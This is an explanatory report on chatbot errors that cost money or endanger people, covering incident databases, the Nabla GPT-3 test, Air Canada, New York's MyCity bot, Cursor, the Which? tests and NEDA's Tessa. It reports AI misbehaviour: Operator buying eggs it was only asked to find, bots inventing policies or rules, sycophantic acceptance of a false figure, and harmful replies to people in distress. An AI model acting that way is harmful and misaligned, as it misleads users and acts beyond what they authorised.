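# Chatbot errors that cost money or endanger people: cases, causes and safeguards

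## What counts as a harmful chatbot error, and how the cases are known

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. The first chatbots, in the 1960s, followed rules written by a programmer. Most chatbots now in public use rely on a language model, which its developer trains on text to produce likely continuations and then trains further to behave as an assistant. Airlines, banks, shops, charities and city governments use chatbots to answer questions from the public, and many people also ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for advice about money, medicines or feelings of despair. Some chatbots have misstated rules to customers who then lost money, and others have given dangerous replies to people in distress. Newer agents, which are language models with tools such as a web browser or a payment wallet, can also take actions, so they may make a mistaken purchase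 or delete something by mistake.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of AI failures. According to its manual for editors, the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an incorrect answer that nobody relies on is usually a product error. The guide counts a chatbot's reply as an incident only if someone relies on it or it involves repeated harmful interaction, psychological injury, a leak of private information, or an action that nobody authorised.

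### The parts of a chatbot

A chatbot's deployer is the business or public body that offers it to users. The model's developer is often a different company, and the model is only one part of the system the customer uses. Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund.

The deployer's software receives the message, looks up who is writing, and attaches the order record and the earlier conversation. If it attaches the wrong order, or drops the beginning of a long conversation to save space, every later stage works from wrong or incomplete information.

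A classifier, a separate model that labels messages, may then check for signs of fraud or suicide risk. It can miss a real warning sign or flag a harmless message. A correct label helps only if the software has a rule for acting on it, such as escalation (passing the conversation to a person).

In the next stage, retrieval, the software searches the shop's documents for passages that seem relevant to the question. It may fetch last year's returns policy, or the general rule without the exception for electrical goods. Even if the model then summarises that text accurately, the customer gets the same kind of wrong answer as if the model had made it up.

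The software now combines several pieces into one long text for the model. The system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions, comes first, followed by the retrieved passages, the conversation and the new message. A deployer can put a mistaken rule in the system prompt or leave out a necessary one. Where the text has a gap, the model can still draw on the large amount of general writing about refunds in its training data. This is one cause of hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the model's sources do not support. The model can also err through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If a customer insists that a friend got a refund after a year, the model may simply agree.

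If the chatbot can issue refunds, the model's output includes a structured request, such as a £40 refund on a particular order, and the deployer's software carries it out. The model may name the wrong order or the wrong amount. Whether the shop then pays out depends on ordinary programming, such as a spending limit, a permission that covers only this customer's orders, or a confirmation step that makes the agent stop and get the user's approval. A final classifier may screen the reply before the customer sees it.

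Someone who has only the final reply usually cannot tell which part of the system failed. Published records seldom help much, because the public databases mostly hold high-level information, enough for broad classification, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Companies normally keep the system prompt, retrieved passages and logs private, so outsiders often have to infer why a chatbot failed.

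### Harm through words and harm through actions

A chatbot's words cause harm when a person believes them and acts on them. For example, a passenger bought tickets after Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed a refund rule. Because the harm depends on a human decision, people can dispute whether the person would have done the same anyway or should have checked the reply. These questions are hardest to settle after a suicide, which rarely has one cause.

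A chatbot that takes actions can cause harm without anyone believing what it says. OpenAI's agent Operator, for example, bought a dozen eggs for a reporter who had asked it only to find cheap ones. Actions also tend to leave a trace, such as a receipt or a missing file, so the argument shifts from what caused the harm to what the user had permitted and what should have stopped the agent.

Atherton and McGregor count a system as an agent only if there is evidence that it took consequential steps through tools or delegated authority. Having access to tools or being marketed as an "agent" is not enough. They also record near harm, but only where something outside the system prevented the damage, as when a bank employee stops a transfer to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. A machine that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not qualify. By the same logic, the archive leaves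 out bad payments blocked by a confirmation step, so it misses the successes of such safeguards and records only their failures.

### Grades of evidence

The known cases rest on five kinds of evidence. A tribunal's finding, such as the one against Air Canada, is the strongest evidence of what happened and who was liable, because both sides have had a chance to argue. It may still contain little about the software, since a tribunal can often settle liability without knowing why a model produced a sentence.

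A company's admission is credible because it runs against the company's interest. But it covers only what the company chose to admit, and a company may accept that an event occurred while disputing that it caused any injury. A reporter's own record, with screenshots or receipts, is first-hand evidence of one occasion. The egg purchase is supported by both kinds of evidence. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* is based on a single article by the reporter who was charged $31.43, and OpenAI acknowledged the failure.

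Researchers' tests have the advantage that others can repeat them. They show what a system can produce under stated conditions and, with enough trials, how often it does so, but the person in danger is usually fictional.

The weakest grade of evidence is an untested allegation on its own in a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Complaints can include long extracts from real conversations, such as those in the complaint from the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. But the plaintiffs' lawyers choose the extracts, and the defendant has not yet answered. The allegations remain untested after a settlement. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep writing "alleged" after a settlement without an admission, to state an admitted event directly but stay cautious about disputed causes, and to report a court's or regulator's finding as a finding.

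Which of these grades of evidence is stronger depends on the question. A thousand trials of a model show how often it fails better than any judgment about one customer does, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone was harmed.

### The Nabla test

A case can change grade as it is retold, as happened with the much-repeated story that a medical chatbot told a patient to kill himself. The story comes from tests of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 by Nabla, a French digital health company. *Doctor GPT-3*, by Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, describes how the company's doctors and engineers tried the model on six uses in rough order of medical sensitivity, from booking appointments to diagnosis. They knew that OpenAI listed diagnosis as an unsupported use.

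The results were poor in several ways. GPT-3 offered a 7pm appointment to a patient who had said 6pm was the latest they could do. It found the charge for an X-ray in a four-page table of insurance benefits but could not add up the charges for several examinations. It also missed a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung.

The notorious exchange took place in the trial of mental health support. *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment* (The Register, 2020) reports that a mock patient wrote of feeling very bad and asked whether to commit suicide, and the chatbot replied, "I think you should." Riera and colleagues write that GPT-3 told "us" that suicide was a good idea. "Us" was the Nabla team, who typed the messages, and no patient took part. The Register added that the software was not meant for production use.

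Later accounts omitted some of these details. In *This bot actually suggests patients to kill themselves*, IndiaAI (2020) mentioned that Nabla was testing GPT-3's abilities, but then wrote that "the patient admitted to feeling suicidal" without indicating there that the patient was invented. The AI Incident Database first filed the episode as an incident, then downgraded it to an "issue", its term for a hazard without a qualifying event. Its page for *Incident 287* still lists "Nabla customers" as the harmed party and, in the same line, gives the deployer as "none".

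This researcher's test shows that GPT-3 could produce such a reply, but not how often, because Riera and colleagues present single examples and give no number of trials. Chance clearly affected the replies. In another exchange the mock patient was sad and did not know what to do, and GPT-3 suggested a walk, a visit to a friend and some recycling. The team also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how readily a model picks less likely words. At a high temperature the same input produced two opposite answers, while at zero the answer was always the same.

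The system tested was also not a complete chatbot in the present sense. The GPT-3 of 2020 had not had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, and Riera and colleagues describe no classifier or escalation procedure around it. They contrast it with Eliza, a rule-based chatbot from 1966 whose developers controlled every possible response. The test is good evidence of a hazard in giving patients access to a raw language model, but it tells us little about how a current assistant would reply.

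### How the databases collect cases

Many of the figures cited about AI failures come from two public collections. One of them, the AI Incident Database, began with a set of links from two researchers. An assistant then searched Google for key words from those links and read the promising results on the first three pages. The database now depends on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most submissions are news articles. Human editors check them and group reports of the same event under one incident.

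The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a far more automated process. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. One language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, so a later article is likely to become a separate entry. The OECD does not independently verify the stories.

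Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 14,530 incidents and hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 19,533 at the start of December 2026. Some entries in this larger collection rest on tests or allegations rather than established harm. One recent entry classifies a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, as realised harm. Another labels a lawsuit by parents against Google an incident because of "at least alleged harm". In the OECD's *AI Chatbots Facilitate Violence and Harm, Raise Mental Health and Safety Concerns*, the machine-written explanation treats a study of chatbots' medical answers as proof that users were harmed, the same confusion as in the Nabla case, though no journalist was involved this time.

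### Why counts give no rate of harm

Better sorting would not turn these collections into a measure of risk. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities, which one can write as a product:

reported cases = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the press

If chatbot use triples and journalists become twice as likely to report a given harm, the number of recorded incidents rises sixfold even though the chatbots are no more dangerous than before. The number also depends on how hard the database's editors search. Between February and April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 incidents, some of them older events that editors found through concentrated searches of Balkan and other southeastern European news.

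Mengesha and colleagues tried to compare reported cases with estimates of how often chatbots encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in American conversations about suicide or self-harm. The OECD's monitor gave eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left one case and three cases respectively. From surveys, traffic figures and OpenAI's data, the team estimated that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with bad replies in 2.4 million and 4 million of them. By these estimates, the number of bad replies rose by two thirds while their share fell from 60% to about 33%.

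The absolute numbers are not very reliable. The estimate applies OpenAI's results on deliberately challenging conversations to every such conversation on every company's chatbot, which probably overstates the failures. The team's model gave only a 58.6% weight to the conclusion that use had grown while harm per use had not. Still, the exercise shows that the two trends can move in opposite directions, which a count of press reports could not have revealed.

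Self-driving cars allow a direct check of the AI Incident Database, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and to declare their mileage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the database month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late press reports raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

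Chatbots have no register like California's. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, notes that Britain and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices but had no comparable rule for chatbots. The European Union's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents with some systems, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't require anyone to publish them.

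The gaps are also systematic. The press favours sudden and shocking events, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A person may grow dependent on a companion chatbot without any single reportable event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives dependency as an example of a harm that such records probably undercount. All of the accounts in the study came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms rather than from the children.

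## Wrong rules from official assistants: Air Canada and New York City

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had "already travelled" could still claim the lower fare by sending in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The dispute that followed was over less than C$900. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, included a screenshot of the reply in its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which also records the airline's defence and Moffatt's loss.

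The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's own page on bereavement travel, which contradicted the chatbot by ruling out requests made after the trip. Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day, and an employee quoted a fare of about C$380 each way. The evidence does not show that the employee said whether travellers could apply later. Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November, between the two flights. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

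### The airline's defence and the tribunal's answer

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal theory. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer. The airline had already conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading, so the remaining issues were whether it was responsible for them, whether it had been careless, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on them.

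Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", which was his phrase, not the airline's. As he recorded it, the argument would also have covered human employees, and the airline gave no reason for it. He answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat window.

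The airline's better argument was that the chatbot's reply linked to the correct rule. Many organisations that deploy chatbots still rely on a version of this defence. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had no way of knowing which part was accurate. This reply is persuasive where a company presents its chatbot as an official source. It might be less persuasive if the chatbot had clearly warned that the linked page took precedence, but the decision mentions no such warning.

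Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02. Moffatt had asked for C$880, but taxes and airport charges would have applied to the cheaper tickets too. The award also seems to be C$10 too low, because the two fares add up to C$1,640.36 but the decision uses a total of C$1,630.36.

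The case is weaker evidence about the technology than its fame suggests. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the chat took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later commentators have still called the error a hallucination, including a security executive quoted in *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025). But an employee may just as well have written the reply, including the link, and nobody corrected it. A small-claims decision also does not bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its side weakly. It relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but did not give the tribunal a copy.

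### New York City's business chatbot

In March 2024 Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small business, brought up the Air Canada case at a public panel. "That can't happen to government," he said. His department had helped create a chatbot for business owners. The city had launched it the previous October as part of its MyCity project. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was meant to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses.

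Reporters at The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, asked the chatbot questions a shopkeeper or landlord might ask and compared its answers with the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the chatbot said businesses could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash. Both are illegal in the city. It also said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which the law forbids except in rare circumstances. Engadget adds that the chatbot was wrong about whether employers must tell staff about schedule changes.

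The answers also varied. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if the landlord failed to make repairs, and the chatbot said no without qualification. When the reporters entered the same words twice, they received two very different replies. The chatbot also answered a question about rental assistance wrongly for The Markup, then correctly when Quartz repeated it. The city may have been editing the system between attempts, as the reporters suspected, or the model may have produced different words by chance. In either case, a single correct reply during testing would have been weak evidence that the chatbot would answer correctly again. The Markup's follow-up articles name no business owner who acted on the advice.

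Mayor Eric Adams conceded that some of the chatbot's answers were wrong but kept it online, Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot*. The city made the chatbot's beta label more prominent and told visitors to check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

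The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. Building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

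### How correct documents can produce a wrong rule

Air Canada had the correct rule on its website, and New York had thousands of pages of official guidance. One possible cause of a wrong answer is the way retrieval software usually chooses passages. The software cuts the organization's documents into short passages in advance and computes a list of numbers for each one, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a customer asks a question, it computes a list for the question too and picks the few passages whose numbers are most similar.

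A search for the passage closest in meaning to a question can miss the passage that contains the rule. For example, a question about taking workers' tips closely resembles a page about reporting tips to the authorities. According to Quartz, the city's chatbot cited its Payroll and Tip Reporting information for the wrong answer, whereas Quartz took the correct rule from the state's Department of Labor. The chatbot's search may have found the nearest page and missed the governing rule, but confirming this would require the city's logs. Splitting documents into passages can also separate a rule from its exception.

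Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, may have had the same trouble. News reports in January 2026 described a customer in Queensland who asked its chatbot about replacing the plug on an extension cord. The journalist Booth writes that the chatbot gave six steps, although only a licensed electrician may legally do this work in Queensland. Bunnings states in its terms of use that the chatbot takes its do-it-yourself guidance from the company's own sites. One of them, Bunnings Workshop, has a page that warns against amateur electrical work and mentions this job. If the page was already online when the customer asked, the chatbot either failed to find it or failed to use it.

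Even when retrieval works, the model can combine true statements into a false one. Aesthetify, a German beauty-treatment company, truthfully advertised that some of its present and former employees were specialists in plastic surgery or dermatology. Its website never said this about the two managing directors, according to the court judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation. The company's chatbot nevertheless called them specialists. The model most likely moved a qualification from one group of doctors to another, an error that checking each source passage separately would not reveal.

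Outdated pages cause a different problem. Last year's price list and this year's are almost identical in meaning, so a search by meaning is unlikely to favor the newer one unless the deployer deletes the old list or makes the software check dates. General-purpose chatbots that search the web have the same weakness. In November 2026 an e-commerce agency in New Zealand asked five of them for Black Friday bargains and checked 58 of the offers against the shops' websites. Edmunds (2026) reports in *Warning AI might send you specials that don't exist* that twelve did not match. Google's Gemini quoted an expired offer of $99 for an air fryer that actually cost $379.99.

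Sometimes no document contains the answer, and the model invents one. In April 2025 users of Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and received a reply signed "Sam", which was written by a chatbot. In the email, which eWeek quotes, the chatbot called a limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature", but the company had no such rule. Goldman describes reports of customers cancelling their subscriptions after the story spread.

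Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell apologised, and the company refunded the user who had raised the problem. The logouts came from a software bug that appeared on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. No help page could have explained them, because the engineers had not yet found the cause. But a customer who asks why something happens expects a reason, and a model can easily supply one, since many software companies do restrict the number of devices. The company has admitted that the chatbot invented the policy, but this explanation of why is an inference, because Truell's statements do not reveal what instructions or documents the chatbot had.

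### The British consumer tests

A user's question can also contain the error. Which?, a British consumer organisation, tested six AI tools in September 2025 with a deliberate mistake, asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings account, and the yearly limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot accepted the wrong figure and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

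The researchers asked each tool 40 common questions about money, law, health, and consumer rights and travel. They used a clean browser and a British internet address each time. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the questions, so specialists at Which? marked 228 answers in total. They judged accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included warning people to seek professional help. In a 2026 follow-up, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions about personal finance and marked the answers on slightly different criteria.

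| Tool | 2025 test, all subjects | 2026 test, money only | Accuracy mark in the 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested |

These figures are average marks, so ChatGPT's 64% does not mean that 36% of its answers were wrong. The rankings also varied between tests. Perplexity came first in one and joint last in the other, and Meta AI, which had the lowest marks in 2025, was one of the tools that caught the planted error. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. OpenAI said its own trials with ChatGPT's search switched on gave different results.

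In the 2026 test, ChatGPT invented a savings product and sent people to a pensions advice service that no longer exists. Two tools gave capital gains tax rates that had been outdated since October 2024. In 2025, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews told users they could leave any slow broadband contract without a penalty, but that right comes from a voluntary code that only some providers have signed.

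### Rulings and disputes in 2026

A saver misled by ChatGPT is in a different legal position from Moffatt, who was a customer of the company whose rule the chatbot misstated. A review for Britain's financial regulator has discussed whether consumers should be able to get compensation from AI firms for inaccurate advice, but Which? says they cannot yet.

For deployers, the clearest ruling of 2026 concerns Aesthetify. A consumer organisation sought an injunction against the false claims about its directors, who are well-known social media personalities. The company replied that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said. On 12 May the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against it and, as the law firm Härting explains, treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The ruling goes further than the Canadian one in that the court could forbid the statements without a customer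 who had relied on them and lost money, because the claim came under Germany's law on unfair competition. According to the law firm CMS, the judgment was not yet final in June 2026, and the company had permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper (2026) sees the ruling as an early sign that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to fixed web pages.

Neither decision settles whether a chatbot can bind a company to a deal. The question came up in June 2026 after Quinn, the chatbot of a BMW dealership in Toronto, offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car. The customer asked for $28,000, and Quinn allegedly replied that this "sounds reasonable". The Autopian reports that an employee soon called to withdraw the offer because an AI had made it by mistake. The dealership honoured it after press coverage, according to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot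 Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026), so no court had to decide.

A Chinese court has rejected a claim based on a chatbot's promise. The chatbot gave a user named Liang false information, insisted that it was right and promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. City News Service reports that the court ruled that the promise was not a binding offer, because an AI has no legal capacity to express an intention. However, the defendant was the chatbot's developer, not a shop whose assistant had quoted terms for a sale.

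In common-law countries a customer might instead appeal to apparent authority, a doctrine under which a company can be bound by a deal its representative had no permission to make, if the company gave the customer good reason to believe the representative had permission. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, discusses a chatbot that gave a customer a code for an 80% discount. When the code failed at the checkout, the customer paid a deposit on a large order and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. It is much harder to argue that a customer reasonably believed in an 80% discount than in a 90-day limit for refund claims, which is an ordinary rule.

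Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat a deployer's AI like its human staff, since a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries by writers it had hired. The comparison holds even though a deployer cannot foresee everything a language model will write, because an employer cannot foresee everything its staff will write either. The deployer at least decides which questions the chatbot may answer. New Zealand's Commerce Commission took a similar position in November 2026, in guidance that creates no new law. It told businesses that they remain accountable for their chatbots under existing rules on misleading conduct and should test them regularly. The maximum fine for a business is NZ$600,000 per breach, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026).

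### How well the usual fixes would have worked

Deployers often have the model cite its sources, but this does not ensure that the answer agrees with them. New York's chatbot cited an official page for its wrong answer about tips, and in the 2025 test Copilot's answer listed Which? as a source but did not follow its advice. A stricter method is to show the customer the relevant passage word for word, which lets a simple program check that those words occur in the deployer's documents. Cursor's chatbot could not have quoted a one-device rule that did not exist, and a sensible system would then have passed the question to a person. Quotation would have been less reliable at preventing the other errors, because the software can accurately quote an outdated page or a rule without its exception.

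For questions about prices and refunds, a deployer can stop the model from composing the answer. The software recognises the subject and displays a paragraph that staff have approved, or fetches the current price from the shop's database. This prevents most invented answers, but the approved paragraph has to be right. If Air Canada's reply was fixed wording written by an employee, every passenger who triggered it got the same wrong rule until someone edited it. Such an error is easy to find, because staff can compare the paragraph with the current policy. The software may also fail to recognise an oddly phrased question about refunds, which is a reason to test many phrasings, perhaps with simulated customers, before the public uses it.

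Some companies have gone further and barred their chatbots from handling certain subjects. The BMW dealership now leaves offers for cars to its staff. Bunnings told Booth that its assistant would refer questions about electrical work, plumbing and other licensed trades to a qualified tradesperson. Such referrals are less convenient for customers, but they do not depend on the model getting the law right.

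Disclaimers have the weakest record. New York's warnings did not correct the chatbot's wrong answers, and they conflicted with its purpose, which was to save business owners from searching the city's pages. Google told Which? that Gemini already reminds people to double-check its answers, yet 65% of frequent users in the organisation's survey said they trusted AI search results to a great or reasonable extent. A disclaimer may still help a company in court, which *Moffatt* did not test, but its effect there is limited. Bunnings tells customers in its terms that they rely on the assistant at their "sole risk", but also acknowledges there that Australian consumer law gives them guarantees it cannot exclude.

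## Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot that gave weight-loss advice

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the largest American charity in its field, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa because it had given visitors to the charity's website dieting tips. Such tips would do most people no harm but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. An earlier version of Tessa had encouraging results in a randomised trial, but it could send only replies written in advance by people. The company that ran Tessa later added a feature that composed new ones.

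### From helpline to chatbot

NEDA had run a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, and a handful of paid staff relied on 90 to 165 volunteers to answer them. The number of contacts had more than doubled since the pandemic began, and many came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and a reply to a message could take 6 to 11 days. Managers told volunteers that legal duties to report abuse and self-harm had raised NEDA's insurance premiums.

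On 31 March 2023, NEDA told its helpline workers, whose union had won certification four days earlier, that it would lay them off. The chair of its board spoke of "a transition to Tessa", expected around 1 June. NEDA denied that the union had influenced the decision. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa had been separate, and that people may have conflated them. But Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in March she told volunteers NEDA would "begin to pivot to the expanded use of AI-assisted technology".

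Tessa had been on NEDA's website since February 2022. In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who is in recovery from an eating disorder, asked it how it supported people with eating disorders. Its ideas included healthy eating habits, and when she asked for details, it gave advice on losing weight. It suggested weekly weighing and a device for measuring body fat. Maxwell replied that she had used one during her illness, and Tessa suggested where to buy one, according to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023). When Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and hated her body, it recommended counting calories.

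NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that NEDA also blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. However, Maxwell's opening question was one any visitor might ask.

The evidence for the replies is strong, since both women published parts of their conversations and NEDA accepted that such content can be harmful. There is less evidence that the replies injured anyone. The founder of another charity, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, said its helpline had taken calls from people who were very upset by Tessa, but the news reports do not identify anyone whose illness got worse.

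### What the trial tested

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that designed Tessa with funding from NEDA. The team started from an online course that uses cognitive behavioural therapy to challenge the ideal of thinness. Earlier studies had found that the course worked better with a human moderator, but moderators were too expensive for a programme meant to reach many people. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team turned the course into an introduction and eight scripted conversations, with Tessa as the guide. The company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software.

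Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, tested the programme on 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 352 to the chatbot and 348 to a waiting list, according to the medical news site MDedge, and followed both groups for six months.

| Outcome | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | Chatbot group improved more (d = 0.20) | Chatbot group improved more (d = 0.19) |
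| Acceptance of the thin ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | Chatbot group improved more (d = 0.29) | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of staying free of an eating disorder, relative to the waiting list | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

The measure d is the difference between the two groups' average improvements, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual women varied. If the results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.20 means that the average woman with the chatbot did better than about 58% of those on the waiting list, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. The odds are easy to mistake for a larger effect. If 90% of the waiting list had stayed well, for example, odds 2.13 times as high would mean that about 95% of the chatbot group had. The confidence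 interval for the 2.13 figure runs from 1.26 to 3.59, so the true effect could be much smaller.

A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because some of the benefit may come from having any programme at all. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) recommends comparing such a chatbot with one that gives unrelated advice. The women in the trial had a mean age of 21, and about 85% of them were white.

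The most important limit for NEDA was that Tessa's designers built it to prevent eating disorders in women who did not yet have one. Chan and colleagues screened out of their trial any volunteers who appeared to be ill already, and gave them referral information that included NEDA's helpline. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how Tessa would serve the people who had been contacting that helpline.

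The scripted Tessa made mistakes too. It asked one user to set a small goal for healthy eating, and when she answered that she would not eat, it congratulated her on her hard work. Chan and colleagues found such exchanges by reading the transcripts, which held 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. They reworded the praise more neutrally, but the new reply still did not address the user's plan to starve herself. A scripted chatbot can give a reply that doesn't fit the user's message, but it could not have produced a weight-loss plan that nobody had written.

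### Who knew that Tessa had changed

Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the company had changed Tessa in 2022 as part of a "systems upgrade". The upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to compose replies. His admission is the best evidence of what caused the failure, although Cass has not published logs linking the feature to Maxwell's conversation.

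Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson replied that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. She told TheWrap that the arrangement allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming". She quoted Rauws as saying that Cass was still trying to work out how "a closed system" had delivered such content. If she quoted him correctly, even the head of Cass did not at first connect the replies with the company's upgrade. Neither side has made the contract public, though it might settle who is right.

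Fitzsimmons-Craft seems not to have known. Shortly before the failure became public, she was still telling NPR that Tessa had a limited set of possible responses and "can't go off the rails".

NEDA had earlier signs of trouble. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating disorders charity, in which Tessa urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Cass removed the wording. Rauws said it came from a script, not the generative feature, while Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. If both are right, someone else had already added text to the programme that the researchers tested. Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant.

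The Washington Times (2023) reports that, after Maxwell's test, Thompson said NEDA had not seen "that kind of commentary or interaction" before. Ostroff's complaint does not flatly contradict her, because advice about snacks is milder than a weight-loss plan. The complaint was still a reason to ask where the text had come from.

Thompson also defended Tessa by citing the trial with 700 women, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*, but that trial tested a version without the generative feature. Sharp and colleagues argue that nobody can assume results for a rule-based chatbot will hold for one that uses AI, or that results for an AI chatbot will hold after an upgrade. They add that the original Tessa was not purely rule-based, because it used an algorithm to judge whether a user's message was positive or negative. But that algorithm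 only helped choose among prewritten replies. After the 2022 upgrade, Tessa could send replies that nobody had read in advance.

### Why ordinary advice was dangerous

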